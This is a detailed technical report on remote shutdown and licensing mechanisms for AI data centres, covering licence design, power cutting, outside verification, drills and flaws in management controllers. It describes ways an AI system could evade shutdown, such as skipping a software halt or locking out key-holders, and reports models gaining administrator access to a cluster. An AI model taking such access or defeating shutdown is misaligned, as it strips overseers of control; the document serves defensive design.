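If each of 100 million blocks needed its own licence, the signatures alone would add 6.4 gigabytes of inward traffic per round. A satellite link of 100 megabits per second could deliver that in about nine minutes, but a 9,600-bit-per-second link would take two months. One 600-bit licence per chip, as in the 2024 design, would take under two hours on the slower link. A single licence for the whole site would take less than a tenth of a second, but the key-holder could no longer withhold permission from individual chips.

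If a block has used 40 licences and number 41 gets lost on the way, the block keeps waiting for number 41 and rejects number 42, because a licence has to match the block's current nonce exactly. The key-holder hears nothing, so they don't know that anything is wrong. Sending each licence many times would help, as it does for stop commands. The block could also accept any higher number within a limit, as the 2024 design does, so that number 42 would work even if number 41 never arrived.

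A block's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, and the block can't use the same licence again. Otherwise, an owner could keep a chip running forever on one licence by restarting it every day. With random nonces, a restarted chip can request a new licence, but over a one-way channel it has to wait for the next one, which could mean a day without work after a brief power cut.

Hourly licences would shorten the wait, but a block that burned one antifuse per licence would need 43,800 antifuses over five years. Petrie allows 2,000 for daily licences, enough for one a day plus about 35 a year for restarts. Alternatively, the key-holder could send a few spare licences in advance, but an owner could use the spares to keep running after the key-holder had withdrawn permission.

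**Stored licences.** A licence for a random nonce works only on a block holding that nonce, but a licence for a predictable nonce can be saved until the block reaches that number. If some chips sat idle for 30 days while daily licences kept arriving, the owner could save 30 licences and run those chips for a month after the key-holder stopped sending them. Rejecting old numbers doesn't prevent this, because the owner can feed the saved licences to the chip in order. In 2024, Petrie suggested that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more, but the chip would need a return path to send that proof.

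The counter-based variant could therefore work over a one-way channel, but it would not guarantee a prompt stop. If the key-holder stops sending licences, the chips can keep working until they have used up every licence they have received.

Putting an expiry date on each licence would prevent this hoarding, but only if the receiver had a clock that the owner couldn't stop or turn back. Such a clock needs its own battery and protection against tampering. It would be very hard to fit a clock into each of thousands of tiny blocks on a chip when the owner controls the power supply. One sealed receiver for each rack or building would be more practical. If its clock failed, a licence receiver would have to stop the equipment, whereas a receiver for stop commands should ignore the expiry date.

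The key-holder could also issue a batch of licences in advance. Petrie's 2024 design lets a chip store several, so a late delivery doesn't interrupt its work. A technician could bring in a month's supply by hand, and the data centre would then need no licensing link. But the key-holder couldn't take the batch back. Dating each licence for a particular day wouldn't change this, because the owner would still hold a valid licence for every day of the month.

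| Kind of licence | Return path | After a power cut | Longest run after the key-holder stops issuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a random nonce | Needed | The chip asks for a new licence | The allowance already on the chip |
| Numbered, sent one at a time | Not needed | The chip waits for the next licence | The current allowance plus any saved licences |
| Numbered, issued in a batch | Not needed | The chip uses another licence from the batch | The whole batch |
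| Dated, with a trusted clock | Not needed | The chip resumes if the date is still valid | Until the last date on any licence issued |

### How long a licence should last

The length of a licence determines how long a dangerous system could keep running and how long a channel outage the operator can withstand. Suppose each licence lasts for a time T, the key-holder sends a new one every R, and a new licence resets the countdown instead of adding to it. If the key-holder stops sending just after a licence arrives, the equipment runs for another T. If the channel breaks just before a licence is due, the equipment runs for only another T − R.

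| Licence length, and longest run after withdrawal (T) | New licence sent every (R) | Longest outage that never interrupts work (T − R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| 1 week | 1 day | 6 days |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |

Sending licences more often narrows the gap between the longest outage the operator can safely tolerate and the longest time a system could run after licences stop, but the tolerable outage is always shorter. An operator who wants to survive a week without contact has to accept that a dangerous system could run for more than a week.

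Published proposals mostly favour long periods between renewals. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests licences that last for days, so that staff have time to restore a broken connection. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give the example of a chip that must install a firmware update every three months to keep working, although the interval could be changed. These periods may suit export controls or treaties, where a violation might last for months, but they are too long for an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI's models gained administrator access to a computing cluster on the same day that a security alert exposed them, so even a one-day licence might have run out too late.

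The times in the table also assume that each new licence resets the countdown. In Petrie's 2025 design, each new licence adds to the allowance instead, so ten one-day licences used together would let a chip run for ten days unless the designer capped the total.

### Using both

Proposals for international agreements usually include one kind of switch or the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. Only *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) listed both.

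A one-way channel can carry both stop commands and licences to continue. In an emergency, the key-holder sends a stop command, which takes effect within seconds if it gets through. If an attacker has blocked the channel, new licences can't get in either, and the equipment stops when the current one runs out. With a one-day licence, jamming the channel delays the shutdown by at most a day. Because the stop command deals with most urgent cases, the operator can also use a longer licence than if licence expiry were the only way to stop the equipment.

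The stop command has to cancel any licences that the owner has saved, or the owner could use one to restart the equipment. If stop commands and licences share one series of numbers, the key-holder can give the stop command a higher number than any licence issued so far, and the receiver will reject those licences. Restarting the equipment would require a new licence with an even higher number.

Stop commands and licences should have separate signing keys. Someone who stole the licence key could keep issuing licences, but the holder of the stop key could still send a stop command. If the thief also blocked the channel and fed forged licences to the receiver, neither sending a stop command nor withholding licences would work, so the licence key needs at least as much protection as the stop key.

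Splitting the licence key among several people has a different effect from splitting the stop key. If four of five members must sign each licence, any two can stop the data centre by refusing. Requiring more signatures therefore makes a licence easier to withhold, but also more likely to lapse by accident. The group would need several chances to sign before the old licence ran out.

The receiver for stop commands and the licence timer should also be separate devices, each able to stop the equipment on its own. If one device did both jobs, a single fault could disable both switches.

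Licences also give the operator a reason to keep the channel working. With a stop command alone, a broken antenna doesn't disrupt the operator's work, and nobody may notice it until an emergency. With licences, the operator has to repair the antenna or the equipment will stop. If both kinds of message use the same antenna and cable, every licence that arrives also shows that this part of the route is open for a stop command.

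## What the signal switches off, and how outsiders confirm it

When a receiver accepts a stop command, or a licence runs out, the current in a wire changes. What stops depends on where that wire goes. Disconnecting the building from the electricity grid, the most familiar idea, works badly on its own because data centres have batteries and generators that take over.

### Losing the grid

Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop" and cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Data centres in Northern Virginia, where they are unusually densely clustered, have made three large switches to backup power since 2024.

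The first was on 10 July 2024, when a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line and caused six faults in 82 seconds, according to the 2025 *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. No fault lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to their own power, and about 1,260 megawatts of that stayed off the grid for hours. Many of the sites had controls that count voltage dips and, after three in a minute, typically move the site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand.

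A second event of about the same size followed on 17 February 2025. The third, on 22 July 2026, was the largest PJM, the regional grid operator, had ever seen. A conductor came loose on another line, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup generation. Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee, comes with a preliminary timeline from the local utility, Dominion. Nearly 3,000 megawatts of demand left the grid in a first wave. The sudden fall in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second wave to leave about a minute later. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

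In these events, the sites' own controls switched to backup power while the surrounding grid was still live. NERC found that utility equipment disconnected none of the load lost in the 2024 event. The events show that backup systems work on a very large scale, but not how long a data centre could keep running if a utility cut it off permanently. That depends mostly on fuel. Sites often store enough for a day or more, and lorries can deliver extra.

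According to NERC, an uninterruptible power supply takes over the instant the grid voltage dips. Some sites have central units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others put units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in each rack. Their batteries last long enough for a diesel generator to start. A third design replaces the battery with a heavy spinning flywheel, which drives a generator until the diesel engine has started.

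Some data centres barely use the grid, so a utility has no switch that would stop them. Fowlie (2026), in *Buying Time, Burning Gas*, cites a count of about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already powering US data centres, with another 90 gigawatts announced or planned. A stricter count in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) includes only projects with on-site power as their main supply. It lists 12, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. Axios also reports that a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026 and ran on diesel generators instead.

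### Cutting power inside the building

The signal has to act between the backup power and the computers. The table compares the places where it could do so. The speeds are typical of the equipment and would vary by site.

| What the signal cuts | When computing stops | Collateral damage | What survives | What prevents a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid supply only | When the fuel runs out | Generator exhaust, and a jolt to the grid | Everything | The utility keeps the line open |
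| Grid supply, batteries and generators | Within a second | Cooling, lighting and door locks may fail too | Weights on disk | Locks on the breakers and generator controls |
| A room's emergency power-off circuit | Within a second | Everything in the room, often including the cooling | Weights on disk | A reset by hand |
| Power to one rack | Within a second | That rack, and any job it shares with others | Weights on disk, and all other racks | A lock on each of the rack's breakers |
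| Chips | Milliseconds to seconds | Only the work on those chips | The surrounding computers, and the weights | A new licence or a signed restart command |
| Network links | It continues | Customers lose their service | The running model | A switch that someone has to reset by hand |
| Decryption keys | It continues until the power goes off | Any other data under the same keys | Files that nobody on site can read | Someone elsewhere holds the only spare key |

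Many computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button, mainly to protect firefighters and anyone receiving an electric shock. The US government catalogue that contains SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration, also contains PE-10, the control on emergency shutoff. PE-10 requires organisations to be able to cut power in an emergency, to put the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and to protect the switches from unauthorised use. It covers switches on the premises, but a shutdown receiver could operate the same circuit from outside. The receiver's signature check would then be part of the protection against unauthorised use that PE-10 requires.

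An emergency power-off circuit interrupts every job in the room, and a company that was training a model loses the work since its last saved copy. If the racks contain their own batteries, opening a breaker upstream leaves the computers running until those batteries are empty. In five more minutes, a rack could send out a 1-terabyte model that a thief had compressed 100-fold, because the resulting 10 gigabytes take only 80 seconds to send over a gigabit link. The signal should therefore disconnect the network before it cuts the power, or at the same time.

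Backup equipment may also undo the shutdown. An automatic transfer switch starts the generators when it detects a dead supply, so the stop signal has to block the generators as well as open the breakers. Grid operators are also pressing data centres to return to normal faster after a disturbance. Utility Dive reports an Irish proposal that would generally require data centres to restore at least 90% of their demand within half a second of the voltage recovering. Controls that do this automatically must not be able to reclose a breaker that the shutdown receiver has opened. Power engineers have long prevented such reclosing with lockout relays, which hold a breaker open until someone resets the relay by hand.

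**Racks with two supplies.** Operators commonly give each rack two separate feeds, so that a fault in one doesn't stop the work. A shutdown has to open both. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips in racks of 72, which makes 1,389 racks and 2,778 feeds. If each breaker has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of sticking, the chance that every one of them opens is

0.999²⁷⁷⁸ ≈ 6%

In the other 94% of cases, at least one rack keeps running, and one rack of modern AI chips can hold a 1-terabyte model in memory. The failure rate is illustrative, but any shutdown that needs thousands of parts to work has this problem. The remedy is a second layer of breakers. If current still flows to a rack after a second or two, the circuit opens a larger breaker upstream. If the larger breakers also stick one time in a thousand, the chance that any rack keeps running falls to about 1 in 360.

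Cutting power rack by rack does less damage than cutting a whole room and lets the key-holder stop one customer's system in a shared building. Many racks already have power strips that staff can switch off over the network, but some of these have had serious security flaws, so a separate breaker with no network connection is safer.

Stopping the chips themselves is the most precise option. Chips that need a licence could halt while the computers around them stay on, which leaves logs intact for investigators. But those computers can still run ordinary software, including any program an AI system had already planted on them.

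Stopping many sites at once would also affect everyone else on the grid. On 22 July 2026, a 3,800-megawatt drop in demand raised the grid's frequency from 60 to 60.092 hertz, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the allowed range. PJM reported no significant effects on reliability. But by Dominion's figures, the two largest clusters in northern Virginia can together draw more than 6,000 megawatts. A key-holder stopping that much computing would ideally warn the grid operator or spread the shutdown over several minutes, if the emergency allowed it.

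### Network links and decryption keys

Cutting the network is the fastest way to stop an AI system from doing harm outside the building, and it does very little damage because the computers keep their work and can resume when the links return. In the example of the hacking system on rented machines, it would end the attacks on hospitals at once. But the model would still be running, and one forgotten connection would let it continue the attacks. Cutting the network is therefore a good first step, with the power cut soon after.

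A power cut stops the model, but the weights remain on disk, and anyone who restores the power can load them again. Erasing the decryption keys prevents this if the weights are stored only in encrypted form. Destroying a 256-bit key makes terabytes of data unreadable in a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting the disks would take hours.

Erasing the key does not stop a model that is already running, because the chips have decrypted the weights and no longer need the key. The shutdown must also cut the power. Memory then loses its contents within seconds or minutes, or more slowly if someone chills it. Erasure also has no effect on an unencrypted copy of the weights or a spare key in another building.

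If the stop signal erases every key on site and someone outside the company holds a sealed copy, the operator can't restart the model without that person's agreement, even with full control of the building and its power. Without that copy, a thief with the signing key could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. An ordinary stop command should therefore erase only the keys on site. Permanent destruction needs a separate command and approval from a larger group of key-holders.

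### Lessons from refineries

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown is already standard in industrial safety. Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. These systems have their own sensors, logic and valves, so they should keep working even if the plant's ordinary control computers fail or are hacked.

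The data-centre equivalent is a circuit that runs from the receiver to the breakers and bypasses the building's management software. Using that software would be cheaper, since it can already switch most of the equipment, but the shutdown would then fail whenever the software did.

Safety engineers also choose what happens when the signal disappears. In a typical plant, a spring closes the fuel valve and an electric current holds it open, so a broken wire shuts off the fuel. Circuit breakers can use either of two kinds of release. One opens the breaker when current flows through a coil, so someone can disable it by cutting the wire. The other, an undervoltage release, keeps the breaker closed only while current flows, so cutting the wire causes a shutdown. An undervoltage release applies the principle behind a licence to the last few metres of cable, where interruptions are much less of a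 concern than on a satellite link.

A loose connection would then stop the site too. Plants reduce false alarms by using three devices and acting only when at least two agree. With three receivers set up this way, a single faulty one can't cause a shutdown. If each has an independent 1% chance of missing a stop command, the chance that at least two miss it is about 3 in 10,000.

"Off" is nearly always the safe state for a refinery furnace, but some AI data centres also run services that hospitals or emergency responders depend on. The operator has to identify those services beforehand and put them on separate racks or at another site. The circuit should also leave fire detection, door locks and some cooling on, which an old-fashioned emergency power-off button may not do.

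### OpenAI's software halt

OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. In November 2026, its *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. If they find a problem, they can raise an alarm or pause the job, depending on the risk. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to make the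 halt immediate.

Control Room works much like a licence. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, but the services that customers use have separate shutdown arrangements.

A circuit breaker takes less than 35 seconds, but the time saved hardly matters when people have to decide first. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's staff have up to 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm, and must pause the activity if they can't. The important advantage of a software halt is that it stops one job, loses almost no work and takes moments to reverse, so staff can use it on a mere suspicion, when they would hesitate to cut the power to 100,000 chips.

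The software halt is weak because its check runs in software on the same infrastructure as the model. A model with administrator access might be able to skip the check, and OpenAI's models gained such access on one cluster in July 2026. Only people with access to OpenAI's network can use the halt, and a regulator would not normally have that access. A hardware shutdown makes sense as the next step if a software halt fails.

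### How outsiders can tell

Feldgoise and colleagues list how to verify a shutdown among the questions that anyone ordering one has to answer. The key-holder can repeat the command over a one-way channel but receives no reply, so they need other evidence to decide whether to send inspectors or ask a utility and the network carriers to act.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it could leak | How someone could fake it |
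|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's electricity meter | The site has stopped drawing grid power | A few bits per reading | Run on generators |
| Meters at the racks | The racks have stopped drawing power | A few bits per reading | Add a cable that bypasses the meter |
| Thermal imaging from outside | The site has stopped giving off most of its heat | Very little | Keep a few racks running, or hide the heat |
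| Inspectors | Breakers are open, racks are cold and seals are intact | Whatever they see, copy or carry out | Hide equipment, delay the visit or bribe someone |
| Cameras | Breakers and indicator lights are in the right position | A great deal, if malicious software controls anything in view | Play back old footage |
| A status bit on its own outward link | A sensor has measured almost no current | Up to 1 bit per message | Tamper with the sensor |

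The utility's meter is poor evidence of a shutdown because a data centre can stop drawing from the grid and keep running on backup power. In Virginia on 22 July 2026, grid demand fell by 3,800 megawatts within about two minutes as data centres switched to backup power. A key-holder who had just sent a stop command and was watching grid demand would have seen what looked like a successful shutdown. Only a meter between the backup supply and the racks would have shown that the racks were still drawing power.

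Any meter reading that leaves the building is a small return path, because software inside can encode data by changing how much power the chips use. A 100,000-chip site whose racks each draw 130 kilowatts uses about 180 megawatts. If its meter reports to the nearest kilowatt, each reading could take any of 180,000 values and carry about 17 bits. At one reading every 15 minutes, a 256-bit key could leak in just under four hours. That rate is an upper limit, because real loads fluctuate too much for such fine control. The thief would also need access to the readings. The operator can lower the limit by reporting only whether power is above or below a threshold, such as 5% of normal.

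Thermal cameras don't require cooperation from anyone inside the data centre. Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which its cooling equipment has to release outdoors. Outsiders can look for that heat from an aircraft, a satellite or across the road. Hot generator exhausts would also reveal a site that had disconnected from the grid but was still running on its own power. But buildings and cooling water take time to cool down, and a small remaining load is easy to miss. One per cent of a 180-megawatt site's power is 1.8 megawatts, enough to run 13 racks.

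Inspectors provide the strongest evidence. They can open cabinets, measure the current in a cable themselves and put numbered seals on the breakers. But they take hours or days to arrive unless they live nearby. They are also a security risk for the operator, because they could walk out with a drive or remember what was on a screen, but inspectors who check power equipment don't need to enter the rooms where staff work on the models.

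Cameras can monitor the breakers continuously, but video carries far more data than a meter. If malicious software controls a single indicator light in view, a camera taking 30 images a second could leak up to 30 bits a second, or a 256-bit key in about nine seconds. One image an hour, showing only the breaker handles, would be much safer. If the handles can be moved only by hand, the software can't use them to send data.

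Someone could also replay old footage. To guard against this, the key-holder can send a random number through the inward channel for the receiver to show on a small display beside the breakers. A genuine picture taken afterwards has to include that number. The number serves as a nonce, as before, but here the key-holder chooses it and the camera returns it. The display must take its number only from the receiver, or malicious software could use it as another light.

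### A status link with a known limit

The most convenient evidence is an automatic status signal. It requires an outward link, and the main objection to a return path was that malicious software could send data out through it. The operator can make that much harder by keeping the status equipment separate from the protected computers. A sensor clipped around the power cables measures the current, a simple circuit compares it with a threshold, and the result, on or off, goes out through its own data diode. The sensor has no data connection to the servers, so software could influence the signal only by changing their power use.

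Sending the signal at fixed times stops software from hiding data in the timing. At one bit a minute, the link can carry at most 1,440 bits a day. Software could still send a decryption key in 4 hours and 16 minutes if it could turn the whole site's power up and down once a minute, though staff would surely notice.

A stricter version stays silent until the receiver accepts a stop command and then reports once a minute for an hour. Once it has reported "off", it can't change back until someone resets it by hand. Over that hour only 61 outcomes are possible, because the first "off" can come in any of the 60 reports or not at all. The most that one shutdown can leak is therefore

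log₂ 61 ≈ 5.9 bits

At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take 44 shutdowns. The figures assume that nobody has altered the hardware, and they are calculated for a possible design rather than measured on an existing product.

Anyone who reaches the wire can easily forge a bare on-off signal. A sealed box at the edge of the site could sign each report before sending it out, together with a counter that prevents old reports from being replayed. The box would belong to the key-holder and hold none of the data centre's secrets. Adding the signature inside the protected area would be a mistake, because many signature schemes include random numbers, and a tampered device could replace those with stolen data.

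The status bit shows only that little current is flowing through certain cables. It can't reveal a hidden power cable or copies of the model elsewhere. The operator might want the threshold high enough to leave some cooling and lighting on. On a 180-megawatt site, a 5% threshold would let 9 megawatts through, enough for almost 70 racks, so separate sensors for each row of racks would be better than one for the building, though each extra sensor could leak a few more bits. In a serious emergency, the key-holder could treat the status signal as a first indication, compare it with a thermal image within the hour and send inspectors afterwards.

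### Running drills

A shutdown circuit spends almost all its life doing nothing, so a fault can go unnoticed until someone needs it. Safety engineers estimate the risk with a simple formula. If a component develops hidden faults at an average rate of λ per year, and staff test it every T years, the average chance that it is out of order when needed is roughly

λT / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault occurs, on average, halfway between tests. Suppose a breaker develops a hidden fault once in 20 years. It has a 1-in-40 chance of failing in an emergency if it is tested once a year, and a 1-in-480 chance if it is tested monthly.

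Nobody will stop an entire AI data centre every month to test its shutdown. Industrial plants have the same problem, and one solution is to move a large safety valve only part of the way, which keeps the flow going and shows that the valve isn't stuck. A data centre can also test its shutdown in parts. Daily drill messages that only light an indicator can test the link and the receiver without shutting anything down.

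Because each rack has two power feeds, staff can test the breakers without stopping any computers. They open one feed while the other carries the load, then swap, so every breaker opens under real conditions. This test would miss a fault that appears only when both feeds have to open together, such as a wiring mistake that leaves one of them out of the emergency circuit.

To find those faults, the operator has to cut racks off completely, but it can do this in small groups. Staff move the work off a group of racks, and the key-holder sends a genuine stop command addressed to that group. In the 100,000-chip example, stopping 27 racks a week would cover the whole site in a year, with about 2% of the chips out of use for an hour or so each time. If the work can't move elsewhere, the operator can wait for planned maintenance.

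These drills also test how outsiders confirm a shutdown. When 27 racks drawing 130 kilowatts each are switched off, the meter reading should fall by about 3.5 megawatts. If it falls by less, either a rack is still running or the meter is wrong. The key-holder should sometimes choose the racks without telling staff in advance, because an operator who knew which racks would be tested could prepare those and neglect the others.

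The full shutdown still needs to be tested at least once, since some faults involve the whole building, such as generators that start when they should stay off. Testing is least disruptive before a new data centre opens, when no customers depend on it. The operator might repeat the test after major electrical work. NERC warns that a large load returning all at once can disturb the grid, so the operator should agree with the utility beforehand how fast the site will power back up.

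## When shutdown and remote access share equipment

A separate shutdown circuit needs its own receiver, wiring and breakers. Most data centres already have equipment that can switch servers off remotely, because administrators need to restart frozen machines. Connecting the shutdown channel to that equipment would save money. But administrators can also use the equipment to operate the servers and change their software, so anyone who broke into the shutdown channel might gain the same control.

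### How administrators switch servers off

Nearly every data-centre server contains a management controller, often called a BMC. It is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own processor, memory and operating system. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) says that only cutting the mains supply stops it.

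Administrators send commands to the controller over a network. The older command system, IPMI, dates from the 1990s, and its current version is from 2004. Redfish, the newer one, uses the same technology as web pages. Most controllers support both and also have their own web page.

Other equipment can stop servers without involving the controller. A networked power strip turns individual sockets on and off. An uninterruptible power supply often has a network card so it can signal servers to shut down before its batteries run out. Building-control software operates the cooling and sometimes the breakers. Many manufacturers also have a support link to equipment they have sold, for finding faults and installing updates.

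| Equipment | How it can stop computing | What else the same access may allow |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Turns off one server | Using its keyboard and screen, choosing its boot disk, replacing firmware |
| Networked power strip | Cuts power to chosen sockets | Changing accounts and settings, reaching other equipment on the network |
| Backup power supply | Cuts its output, or tells servers to shut down | Changing power settings, replacing firmware |
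| Building-control software | Opens breakers, or stops the cooling | Changing temperatures, silencing alarms, opening doors |
| Manufacturer's support link | Sends any command the equipment accepts | Installing new software |

### What comes with the power button

A management controller lets administrators do almost everything they could do standing in front of the server. Moore lists the keyboard, screen and mouse, the power button, firmware updates and a text console, all behind one login. The controller can also present a file on an administrator's laptop to the server as if it were a disk, and start the server from it. Staff use this to install an operating system on a machine in another city. An intruder with the same login could start the server with their own software and read any disk the company had not encrypted.

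Encryption helps less if the controller can read the server's memory. On some HPE servers, the controller has direct access to a 16-megabyte window of that memory, and the server's operating system cannot detect when the controller uses it. In 2019, researchers used this access to recover the encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder could look for the key to a model's weights in the same way. The AI chips that the draft SL5 standard calls for would prevent this, because they keep the key inside the chip.

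The standard IPMI permission levels are too coarse to restrict a key-holder's account to shutting servers down. Each account has a level, such as User, Operator or Administrator, and the firmware sets a minimum level for each command. Moore compared these minimum levels across manufacturers and found that turning a server on or off required Operator level in 24 of 25 product entries, while choosing the disk it starts from required Operator level in 25 of 26. Someone whose account can stop a server can therefore usually also choose what it runs next. Moore cautions that devices may enforce different levels from those written in the firmware.

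IPMI also uses one command to turn a server off, turn it on and restart it, so permission to stop a server includes permission to start it. Redfish's standard roles likewise combine control of the power with control of the boot disk. According to *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026), IPMI, Redfish, the web page and the remote console often accept the same credentials. Someone who steals a password for one may therefore not need another.

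### Theft, sabotage and a disabled switch

An intruder who reaches shared equipment could steal the model, sabotage the data centre or prevent a shutdown. A one-way link protects only against theft, because it carries signals into the data centre but not out.

| | Theft | Sabotage | Disabled shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the intruder does | Copies the weights out through remote access | Cuts power, restarts servers repeatedly or damages them | Blocks the stop command, or fakes its effect |
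| Whether data has to leave the building | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a one-way link prevents it | Yes, on that link | No | No |
| What else helps | Keys that only the AI chips can read | Signed commands that can only stop equipment | A shutdown circuit that the servers can't reach |

A thief needs a return path to get data out, and a management controller provides a good one. Its network port commonly runs at 100 megabits or 1 gigabit per second. At the lower speed, sending a 1-terabyte model out through one controller would take about 22 hours, and a large data centre has thousands of controllers.

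**Sabotage** needs only inward commands, which a data diode lets through.

**Disabling the shutdown** may not require an outside connection, because the intruder could be the AI system itself. Manufacturers let a server's own operating system manage its controller so that staff can set up new machines. On controllers that run the open-source firmware OpenBMC, Moore found that a program with full control of the server can create accounts and change passwords without logging in to the controller. A filter can restrict this, but the operator has to turn it on. Some HPE servers offer similar access. On such servers, an AI system with the kind of administrator access that OpenAI's models had in July 2026 could lock the key-holder out of every controller in the cluster.

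Malicious firmware would be harder to notice than a changed password. In 2021, researchers reported iLOBleed, malware that had infected controllers on HPE servers since about 2020. When administrators tried to update the firmware, the malware faked the installation and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove such malware, because the controller's firmware is stored on a separate memory chip. Firmware that can fake an update could presumably also report that a server was off while it was still running.

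### Flaws in management controllers

Many server manufacturers buy their controllers' firmware from one company, AMI, so a single flaw can affect competing brands. According to SecurityWeek, AMI's firmware runs in millions of devices, including some from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia.

*Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, that let an attacker bypass the Redfish login and create an administrator account. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on models from HPE and Asus and found it in the code of an ASRock Rack device. The HPE model, the Cray XD670, is an AI server that holds eight Nvidia H100 chips. A search found about 1,000 controllers on the public internet that might be vulnerable. AMI had already fixed a similar login flaw that Eclypsium reported in 2023.

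Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker could install malware, ruin parts of the motherboard, or put the server into an endless restart loop that the owner couldn't stop. From one controller, the attacker might send the same commands to every other controller on the management network. If a shutdown channel relied on these controllers, the attacker could use it to turn servers on or off.

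AMI released a fix, but server manufacturers had to build it into their own updates, and customers then had to take machines out of service to install them. Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published its findings, but on 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July for applying the manufacturer's remedy or ceasing to use the product. An operator in the middle of a long training run would be tempted to put off the update, and until then a shutdown that relied on the controllers would stay vulnerable.

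Controllers from Supermicro, another large maker of AI servers, are meant to install only firmware that carries the company's signature. In September 2025, the security company Binarly disclosed two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, that let someone with administrator access install altered firmware. One bypassed a fix that Supermicro had released in January for an earlier flaw. Supermicro issued new firmware and said it knew of no attacks.

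The Supermicro flaws are less useful to an outsider than the AMI flaw because exploiting them requires an administrator login. But someone who bypassed the login on one controller, or an AI system that already controlled a server, might use such a flaw to remain there permanently.

**Exposure to the internet.** Controllers should never be reachable from the public internet, but Moore's 2026 scan found 83,659 that were. It also found 875 networked power strips and 27,796 decoys that researchers or defenders had set up to attract attackers. Plumb reports that a separate search by the security company Lava found 36,872 controllers that accepted IPMI connections. About two-thirds of them sent a scrambled form of a password to anyone who requested it. An attacker can then try to guess the password without contacting the controller again.

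Researchers published this weakness in 2013. A firmware update can't fix it, because the IPMI 2.0 standard requires the exchange that reveals the scrambled password, so an operator has to disable IPMI or isolate it. The scans show how widespread poor configuration is, but not how well AI companies protect their controllers, since a careful operator keeps them on a private network that an internet scan can't reach.

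A private network also needs protection from flaws that nobody has published yet. TechSpot reports that Moore's talk revealed more than a dozen new flaws in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and others. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, adds OpenBMC and Raritan power devices, and warns that the flaws may let attackers cross from one part of a network into another. runZero held back technical details while manufacturers prepared fixes.

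### Flaws in power and cooling equipment

Connecting a shutdown channel to power equipment can still create security risks, even though power equipment has fewer functions than a management controller. In August 2023, the security company Trellix reported nine flaws in two common products. Four were in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise, which manages power equipment across a data centre, and five were in Dataprobe's iBoot, a networked power strip. An attacker could combine the flaws to bypass the login and take full control, then cut the power to connected servers or use the equipment to attack the rest of the network. Both manufacturers had released fixes by the time Trellix published its findings, and Trellix knew of no attacks.

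Researchers studying AI data centres have found similar problems in larger equipment. Amir Zaltzman, of the security company Claroty, described two cases in a 2026 talk for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. One involved the network card of a popular uninterruptible power supply. The supply fills a room and costs thousands of dollars, so the researchers bought only the card and worked out which pins to power to start it. They found a series of flaws that let an attacker take over the whole supply and shut down servers remotely.

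The other case was a controller that runs a data centre's chillers, compressors and air conditioning. According to Zaltzman, an attacker could use its flaws to stop the cooling and cause "proper meltdowns". AI chips normally slow down or switch off when they overheat, so an outage seems more likely than lasting damage. The talk's published summary doesn't identify either product or give the number of exposed devices, so operators can't tell from it whether they need a fix.

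Security staff often pay less attention to building equipment than to servers. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says that people aren't thinking about cooling, fire suppression and access control, and that an attacker who compromised those systems "could essentially shut down all those computers". US guidance has the same gap for now. The 2026 draft guidance on AI data-centre security from NIST, the US standards agency, leaves power and cooling controls to a related initiative, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein.

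A shutdown channel could make this weakness worse. If an operator connects the receiver to building-control software, an intruder in that software might be able to switch the building off without the key-holder's signature, or stop a genuine command from reaching the breakers.

### Modems, solar panels and buses

Other industries have already had cases in which someone used a maintenance connection to disable equipment, or could have.

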